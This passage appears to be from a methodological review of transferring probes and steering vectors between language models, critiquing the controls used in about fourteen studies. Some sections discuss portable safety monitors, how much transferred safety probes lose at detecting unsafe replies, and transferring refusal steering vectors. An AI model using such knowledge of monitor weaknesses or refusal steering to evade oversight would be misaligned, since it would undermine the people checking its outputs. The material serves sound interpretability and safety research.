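The rotation did about as well as the probe rule in ten of the twelve combinations. A rotation has much less freedom to fit the data than a ridge map, so it's unlikely that these probes worked only because the map was flexible.

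### Shared anchor texts instead of a fitted map

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map at all. They choose a set of anchor texts and run both models on them. They then describe every other text by the angles between its activation and those of the anchors:

θᵢ = arccos(h·aᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖)),

where aᵢ is the activation for anchor i. With 300 anchors, each text becomes a list of 300 angles in any model, whatever its width, and the seventeenth number always refers to the seventeenth anchor. The researcher trains a probe on these angles in the source and applies it unchanged in the target.

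For example, suppose the source's activations are (1, 0) for an anchor that praises a meal, (0, 1) for one that criticises it, and (2, 1) for a new review. The angles from the review to the anchors are 27° and 63°. If the target's activations for the same three texts are (0, 0, 5), (5, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 10), the angles are the same, so a probe that subtracts the first angle from the second gives the same result in both models. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's activations leaves the angles unchanged, but shifting them or stretching one axis can change them. Bakker and Louizos usually join the activations from all layers into one list before computing the angles, so they don't have to choose a pair of layers.

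Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and depth, so a probe can be transferred between them without anchors. Bakker and Louizos did this on multiple-choice questions with two or four options, taken from three data sets. Some probes predicted the letter the model would choose, and others predicted the correct letter. The table gives the average AUROC for each type of label, in percent, so chance is 50.

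| Predicted label | Raw activations, transferred | Anchor angles, transferred | Raw activations, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter the model chooses | 51.7 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| Correct letter | 44.4 | 88.7 | 93.4 |
| Average | 48.0 | 94.0 | 96.6 |

The last column is an average over six models, so it is only a rough ceiling for this pair. Raw activations were bound to fail because two models' coordinates don't match even when their widths are equal. The rise from 48.0 to 94.0 is therefore weak evidence about what the anchors contribute.

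The average also combines an easy label, the letter the model chooses, with a harder one, the correct letter. Bakker and Louizos read the activation just before the model writes its answer, when it must already encode the next letter, so predicting the chosen letter is close to detecting the label directions described in the previous section. The correct letter is more interesting, but a probe can also predict it by detecting the model's choice. On the two-option version of TruthfulQA, the six models answer 68.8% of questions correctly, so a probe that detected only their choice would score about 69. The transferred probes for the correct letter averaged 72.5, compared with 89.1 for same-model anchored probes.

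Two other results fit this explanation. Across 36 combinations of model and data set, the target's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.976 with how well the transferred probes predicted the correct letter. And a probe from a Llama model with one billion parameters scored 68.2 in that model but 94.8 in one with 70 billion. Bakker and Louizos conclude that transfer into weak models is difficult. It seems at least as likely that the probes detect the answer a model is about to give, and that strong models are usually right. The researcher could test this by scoring each question with the target's own probabilities for the two letters and checking whether the transferred probe does better.

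Their safety probes predict whether Llama Guard, a separate classifier, would label a model's reply unsafe. Llama Guard receives only the prompt and the reply, so this label is also a property of the text, even though the monitored model wrote part of it. The results also show that AUROC can understate the loss from transfer. On BeaverTails, one of the two safety data sets, AUROC fell from 94.9 for same-model probes to 86.4 for transferred ones. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the share of unsafe replies caught fell from 82.0% to 63.5%.

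### What the anchors can leak

Using anchors removes the fitted map, but the target's own concept direction can still enter through the anchors. A linear probe on the angles computes Σᵢ βᵢθᵢ. Since an angle shrinks as the cosine grows, this score behaves roughly like a linear probe on the target's activations with the direction

−Σᵢ βᵢ aᵢ/‖aᵢ‖.

The weights βᵢ come from the source model and the activations aᵢ from the target. If the weights separate positive anchors from negative ones, the direction will resemble the difference between the target's own mean activations on the two groups.

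Random source activations can produce such weights if the anchors are also among the probe's labelled training texts. In a space with thousands of dimensions, each anchor would be at 0° to itself and about 90° to every other text. A probe trained on these angles could learn only which anchors are positive. In the target model, it would then give high scores to texts that resemble the positive anchors, so it could work without any information from a real source model.

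Bakker and Louizos allow this overlap. In the multiple-choice experiments, they draw 300 anchors from a training set of about 470 to 600 questions, so half or more of the labelled questions may also be anchors. They never use test questions as anchors, which prevents direct memorisation of the test but not this kind of leak.

Some failed transfers suggest that the leak isn't complete. For Llama-3.2-3B on two-option TruthfulQA, the model's own probe works well, but probes from the other five models average 46.4. For GPT-OSS-20B, transferred probes predict whether a mathematical solution will be correct with an AUROC of 52.4, while a probe trained on the model reaches about 78.5. If the anchors had supplied a good native direction, these transfers should have worked. But a mean difference can be a poor probe even where a trained probe works, so the failures don't rule out a leak elsewhere.

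They also tested how much anchor matching matters by hiding which anchor was which and trying to match them across models using only the distances between anchors. This recovered 20.7% of the matches, compared with 0.16% expected by chance, and the probes kept more than 90% of their original AUROC. But a useless probe would still score an AUROC of 50, so a probe that started at 86 and kept 90% of that would keep only about three quarters of its advantage over chance.

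Bakker and Louizos take this as a sign that the probes rely on how the anchors are organised by meaning rather than on exact matches. But a wrong match may still pair two anchors with the same label, which would preserve the target's contrast. Replacing each anchor's final prompt activation with an average over the model's own reply also preserves the contrast, and it changed the transferred AUROC by at most 2.7 points.

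A cleaner test would use neutral anchors, such as Wikipedia sentences, or at least anchors from outside the labelled texts. The researcher should also repeat the experiment with a random source, and with the target's anchors in a completely random order.

### Comparisons for a transferred probe

As with steering vectors, the result depends on which target-native probe the researcher chooses for comparison. When Bakker and Louizos predicted whether a model's mathematical solution would be correct, transferred probes reached an AUROC of 0.780. A native probe on one layer's raw activations reached 0.779, which makes the transfer look perfect. A native probe on anchor angles reached 0.818, and compared with that probe, the transferred probes kept 88% of the above-chance AUROC. A weak native probe can also make the ratio absurdly high. Gemma's own mean difference detects sentiment with an AUROC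 of only 0.631, and when Sadeghi and Becker used it as the baseline, probes transferred from the other models had ratios above 2.

A text-only classifier shows how well the label can be predicted without looking inside the target model. It can be as simple as a regression on word counts, trained on the same labelled texts as the source probe. If it does as well as the transferred probe, the probe's success may reflect only vocabulary. For labels that depend on a model's behaviour, the researcher should train the classifier on the source's labels and test it on the target's. In the "unknown" experiment, that would mean training it on only the questions and LLaMA's failures, then using it to predict Qwen's failures. The popularity of each question's subject, which the data set includes, would be an even simpler predictor.

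Output entropy shows whether the target's next-word probabilities already contain the information. It is

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability of each possible first token v of the answer. A high value means that the model is undecided. Sadeghi and Becker compared it with native probes and found that it separated wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently from those it kept repeating with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the probes. Transferred probes also flagged the inconsistent errors more often, by 15 to 32 percentage points, but that is no evidence of hidden information if the output shows the difference more clearly.

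On the broader question of whether any of the six answers was correct, the native probe scored 0.15 higher than entropy in LLaMA and 0.11 higher in Gemma. In Qwen the two were nearly equal, at 0.877 and 0.879. However, the paper elsewhere reports 0.945 for what appears to be the same Qwen probe, so the Qwen comparison is uncertain.

Permuting the labels shows how well a meaningless probe can score. The procedure is the same as for steering vectors, except that the researcher retrains the source probe on the permuted labels and tests the transferred probe against the real ones. The results can again vary widely. Bakker and Louizos's raw transfers between Llama and Mistral had an average AUROC of 48.0 but ranged from 19.6 to 69.5. With 200 test questions, the sampling error of a chance-level score is only about 4 points, so most of that range must come from the directions. An AUROC of 70 may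 therefore be unremarkable for a single transferred probe. The researcher also shouldn't reverse a probe's sign after seeing the result, since that would turn 19.6 into 80.4.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a related control, the control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising words, so they measured selectivity, which is how much better the probe does on the real task than on the control task. Permuted labels are instead assigned to whole texts, so a probe can't learn anything from them that would apply to new texts.

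A researcher could assign a random label to each product named in the reviews, train a probe on the source model to predict those labels, and test the transferred probe on new reviews of the same products. If this probe scores as well as the sentiment probe, the map between the models preserves the identity of individual words well enough for a memorised word list to transfer, and the sentiment probe may depend on such a list too.

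### Why a working probe may not steer

A probe can succeed by using numbers that vary with the label, even if the target model doesn't use them to produce its output. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (s + n, n), where s is 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones, and n is unrelated variation, such as the review's formality. The probe (1, −1) gives the score s and separates the reviews perfectly, because the second number cancels the variation in the first. But the mean difference between the classes is (1, 0). If the model's output depends on sentiment through the first number and on formality through the second, steering with (1, −1) also makes the text less formal, and the component that does this accounts for half the vector's squared length.

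Conversely, Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness has an AUROC of only 0.596, close to chance, yet steering with it raises the model's preference for true answers.

A transferred probe with a high AUROC can therefore support the claim that the map matches the directions in which two models encode a concept, provided that the map was fitted independently and the probe beats the baselines. It can't show that the direction affects the target's output. Showing that requires transferring the source's steering vector by the steering rule and measuring how the target's output changes.

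## Which controls published studies have used

Published transfer studies nearly always compare the transferred vector or probe with the target model's own. They compare it with a random direction much less often, and few measure side effects. The table below covers fourteen studies from 2023 to 2026. This section first describes three of them in more detail because their results depend heavily on the controls they included or left out.

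### LM-Steer, an early transfer test

In *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced LM-Steer, which changes each word's output vector from e to e + εWe and leaves the activations unchanged. W is a trained matrix and ε sets the strength. If c is the final activation, the word's score changes from c·e to c·e + εc·We. For the transfer test, they trained W on comments labelled toxic or non-toxic to make GPT-2 large less toxic.

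To transfer W, they fitted a matrix H that turns the target's output vectors into the source's, using 4,000 words that appear in both vocabularies. They then used HᵀWH in the target. This applies H to the target's activations as well as its output vectors, which is only safe if H preserves lengths and angles. Suppose the target's output vectors are half as long as the source's and its activations twice as long. Each word then gets the same score in both models. H correctly doubles the output vectors, but it also doubles the activations, making them four times as long as the source's and the steering four times too strong.

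The transferred matrix made the generated text unstable at larger strengths, so Han and colleagues cut the strength to a tenth. They attribute the instability to the imperfect match between the models' output vectors. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* relies on the same assumption, because it fits a map on output vectors and then applies it to steering vectors.

The main measure was the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over 10,000 prompts. GPT-2 small scored 0.527 without steering, 0.296 with its own matrix and 0.307 with the one from GPT-2 large, so the transferred matrix reduced toxicity by about 95% as much as the model's own. The transferred matrix did worse in GPT-2 medium, which scored 0.308 with it and 0.215 with its own.

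A simpler method might explain much of this. In GPT-2 large, adding a fixed, learned amount to each word's score lowered toxicity to 0.270, nearly as far as LM-Steer did (0.249). All GPT-2 models share a vocabulary, so the researchers could have copied those amounts from one model to another without a map. The transfer test includes neither this comparison nor one with a random or shuffled H. The 95% therefore doesn't show that anything more than a list of toxic words had to carry over.

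### Bello and colleagues' tests on Gemma

Bello and colleagues proposed that when two models share a tokenizer and training data, a matrix plus an offset can turn one model's activations into the other's. They pictured each model's activations as a projection of a larger feature space that all such models share.

Bello and colleagues first compared feature vectors between models, without steering. Sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B each provide a list of 16,384 feature vectors, and they used a single matrix to predict the smaller model's list from the larger model's. The total error was about 114, much lower than for random matrices of the same shape, and they call this strong evidence for their framework.

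The error may be no better than chance. Feature vectors in such autoencoders usually have length 1, which would give the whole list a size of √16,384, or 128. With 3,584 numbers per feature, least squares explains about 22% of the variation in any unrelated list, because 3,584/16,384 is 0.22. That leaves an error of 128 × √0.78, or about 113. The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger. This calculation isn't in the paper, and it assumes the vectors have length 1. A chance-level result would not be surprising, because separately trained autoencoders list their features in arbitrary order and the fit pairs them by position.

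For steering, they fitted maps from layer 20 of the smaller model to layer 20 of the larger one, using text from the Pile, a large general collection. For the chat versions of the models, conversations made up a third of the text. The paper recommends mapping between layers at similar relative depths, but layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and only about halfway through the larger. Chen and colleagues, who matched layers by correlation, paired layer 20 of the smaller model with layer 33 of the larger.

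They first steered the larger model towards capital letters, dogs and French, mainly to compare a map from the smaller model's autoencoder features with a map from its activations. The map from the autoencoder features worked better.

The main behaviour was refusal. They computed the vector from 128 harmless and 128 harmful instructions, steered at a range of strengths, and asked GPT-4.1 whether each reply to a harmful prompt was harmless. They conclude that the transferred vector has the same effect as the native one. However, each average comes from 15 replies. If two rates are near 50%, the standard error of their difference is about 18 percentage points, so a considerably less effective vector could have looked equally good.

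They also used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as narcissism and openness. Each question's score was the logit of the answer showing the trait minus the logit of the other answer. They correlated the larger model's scores under native steering with its scores under transferred steering. The average correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.98, and they took this to mean that the two kinds of steering were comparably effective.

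The correlation can be high even if the transferred vector does nothing, because the questions already have different scores without steering. Suppose three questions have unsteered scores of −2, 0 and 3. If the native vector raises each score by 1 and the transferred vector has no effect, the correlation is still 1. Subtracting the unsteered scores before computing the correlation would fix this, and steering with a random vector would show how high the correlation gets when nothing transfers. The paper also reports mean squared differences between the two sets of scores, from 0.005 to 0.096, but these are hard to judge without the size of the native effect.

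Since the transferred vectors include the map's offset, Bello and colleagues could also have steered with the offset alone. If that had changed the answers about as much, the source vector would have contributed little.

### A preregistered test with an untrained map

For *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) wrote down the success criteria before running each test. The study covers Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base. The first three are decoder-only models, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, while FLAN-T5 also has an encoder, in which each token can draw on the whole text. To map between models, the study uses a neural network trained to turn the source model's middle-layer activations into the target model's.

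The first test used 20 held-out questions. Cárdenas Piepereit mapped the source's activation for each question and counted a success if the nearest of the target's own 20 activations was for the same question. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The baseline was a network of the same design with random weights.

The second test measured an effect on the output. The target received the prompt "Answer:", and the mapped activation replaced the target's own at the last token, after a middle layer. The target then generated 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the activation for this text was closest to the target's activation for the question given to the source. Ten questions with three random seeds each gave 30 trials per pair. The control used the mapped activation for a different question.

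| Source → target | Retrieval, trained map | Retrieval, untrained map | Output test, right question | Output test, wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Phi-3 | 45% | 5% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 → Mistral | 50% | 15% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 → Mistral | 45% | 5% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 → FLAN-T5 | 5% | 5% | | |

The control with an untrained map shows that training the map mattered, but testing whether the source model's training mattered would require an untrained source model. Cárdenas Piepereit compared trained and untrained models only for general similarity, and only for Qwen2 and FLAN-T5.

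By CKA, the middle layers of the two untrained models scored as far more similar (0.81 to 0.82) than those of the trained models (0.013 to 0.015). A measure based on shared nearest neighbours gave the expected order, with the trained models more similar (0.18 to 0.30) than the untrained ones (0.05 to 0.06). Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the CKA result to a few very large activation entries and relies on the second measure, but acknowledges that this choice came after the results.

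In the output test, only the transfer from Qwen2 to Phi-3 met the criterion, with seven successes in 30 trials against none for the control. The corrected p-value of 0.047 assumes that the 30 trials are independent, but they come from only ten questions. The seven successes could come from as few as three questions. Counted by question, three successes against none would give an uncorrected p-value of 0.25. The published trial records should show which questions the successes came from.

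The successful outputs also rarely answered the question. Given the activation for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle, and a question about bicycle wheels led to text about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore claims only that an activation pattern had a causal effect, not that its meaning carried over.

The output test does not fully support the title's conclusion that transfer depends on architecture, because Phi-3 and Mistral are both decoder-only models and FLAN-T5 was not in that test. The paper lists model size, instruction training, the choice of layer and reduced numerical precision as possible reasons for the failures with Mistral. A target-native comparison would have narrowed these down. If Mistral's own activation for a question had also failed to influence the text, the problem would have been the intervention rather than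 the map.

### Fourteen studies compared

Entries in the table below describe the transfer test unless otherwise noted. "Not reported" means the paper describes its transfer test without mentioning the control, and "not done" means the planned design used something else. A blank cell means the column doesn't apply or there is no firm basis for an entry, and the counts that follow exclude blanks. A concept counts as kept out if the researchers fitted the map without texts or words chosen to represent it.

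| Study | Map fitted on | Concept kept out | Random direction | Random, shuffled or untrained map | Native comparison | How layers were chosen | Test size | Side effects | Model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 2023 | Output vectors of 4,000 words | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | | 10,000 prompts | Instability noted | GPT-2 and GPT-J |
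| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | Concept texts | In one test | | Random map | Yes | | 50 questions per concept | | Same and different |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Web pages | Yes | Random features, probes only | Not reported | Yes | Correlation with a chosen source layer | 163 prompts | Not reported | Same |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | Output vectors of 100,000 tokens | No | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | 1,199 prompts for toxicity | Not reported | Same |
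| Bello and colleagues, 2025 | General text, some chat | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | Search over layers and strengths | 15 replies per strength for refusal | Not reported | Same |
| Gorbett and Jana, 2026 | Exam questions | No, same exam | | | Yes | Several depths reported | 100 questions | | Different |
| Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026 | Sentences and questions | New questions | Not done, wrong question instead | Untrained map, retrieval only | Not reported | Fixed in advance | 20 and 10 questions | Not reported | Different |
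| Yuan and Vlachos, 2026 | Concept texts, then Wikipedia | In second map | Source model only | Random rotation | Yes | | Not reported | Source model only | Different |
| Sudakov and colleagues, 2026 | | | | | | Learned blend of layers | 42 model pairs | | Same and different |
| Bakker and Louizos, 2026 | No map, 300 anchor texts | No | | Anchors mostly mismatched | Yes | All layers joined | 200 multiple-choice questions | | Different |
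| Sadeghi and Becker, 2026 | Wikipedia | Yes | One of three concepts | Wrong transfer rule instead | Yes | Fixed in advance | 1,000 reviews, half of TruthfulQA | Unrelated predictions | Different |
| Murphy and Brostow, 2026 | 6,000 words | Yes | | Shuffled word pairs | Yes | Several depths reported | 300 words | 2,499 other words | Five families |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2026 | Everyday questions, some concept texts | In basic map | Yes | | Yes | | | | |
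| Syed, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | | Yes | | | | Different |

### Common and rare controls

The native comparison is the only control that almost every study includes, appearing in twelve of the thirteen studies with an entry. Researchers have a practical reason to run it, since they can use it to measure how well the transfer worked.

Random directions are a much rarer control. None of the studies from 2023 to 2025 is listed as steering a target model with one, although Huang and colleagues' random map serves a similar purpose. In 2026, Syed compared steering results against random directions, as did Armstrong and colleagues. Sadeghi and Becker did so for one of three concepts.

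Controls on the map also became more common. Only one of the five earlier studies, by Huang and colleagues, used one, while four of the 2026 studies did. These controls aren't interchangeable, because Murphy and Brostow refitted their map on shuffled pairs, while the untrained map and the random rotation involved no fitting. None of the listed controls is an untrained source model.

Excluding the concept from the fitting data was already an established practice in 2025, when Chen and colleagues and Bello and colleagues both used general text, but it still isn't universal. Huang and colleagues and Yuan and Vlachos fitted one map on concept texts and another on different material, which at least allows a comparison. The table omits another 2025 study, by Oozeer and colleagues. According to Bello and colleagues, that study mainly used a nonlinear map and trained it on the same data as the steering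 vectors, a combination that risks both leakage and memorisation.

When a map is fitted on a vocabulary, keeping the concept out of the fitting data would mean removing the words related to it. Lee and colleagues can't have removed many, because they asked for 100,000 tokens and GPT-2's whole vocabulary has only about 50,000. The map they used to transfer toxicity vectors must therefore have been fitted on most swear words.

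The two studies that fixed their layers in advance are both from 2026. Chen and colleagues came close with their correlation rule, but they describe their starting layer in the smaller model as arbitrary. Gorbett and Jana reported results at several depths, as did Murphy and Brostow, so readers can see how much the choice of layer matters.

Test sizes show no clear trend over time. They range from 15 replies per steering strength to 10,000 prompts, and both extremes come from before 2026. These numbers are hard to compare, because 300 different words may test a map more broadly than thousands of prompts about toxicity.

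The side-effects column has the fewest entries apart from the one for untrained sources. Only two studies, by Sadeghi and Becker and by Murphy and Brostow, are listed as measuring side effects in the target model. Han and colleagues measured fluency and diversity carefully for native steering, but for the transfer they mention only the instability.

Three of the four 2025 studies used models from a single family, while every 2026 study with a clear entry used models from different families. This is the clearest change between the two years, and it makes the later successes more informative. Models in one family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data, so a match between them is weak evidence that independently built models would match.

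The sample is small and the studies ask different questions, so the changes may partly reflect which studies it includes. For example, a probe study has no steering side effects to measure. The number of filled cells is also a poor way to rank the studies, because one well-chosen control can be more informative than several weak ones.

### Why studies leave controls out

When researchers explain a gap in their controls, they mostly cite limited computing resources. Cárdenas Piepereit lacked the memory to run untrained versions of Phi-3 and Mistral, and ran the experiments on ordinary processors, which limited the number of trials and layers. Bello and colleagues describe a map that would combine all source layers so that they wouldn't have to choose one, but they didn't train it because it would take too much compute.

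The other common reason is that tokenizers from different model families split text differently, so their tokens don't pair up one to one. Bello and colleagues call this a major obstacle to transfer between families, and Chen and colleagues list their restriction to one family and tokenizer as a limitation. Later studies often avoided the problem by pairing one activation per text, usually at the last token. This works for vectors computed at that position, but it provides far fewer pairs for fitting the map than using every token would.

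Neither reason explains why some studies didn't test random vectors. A random vector needs no second model, fitted map or matching tokens, and testing one takes about as much compute as testing the transferred vector again. Bello and colleagues' refusal test would have needed 15 more replies at each strength. The four studies from 2023 and 2025 that left this comparison out of their steering tests don't explain why.
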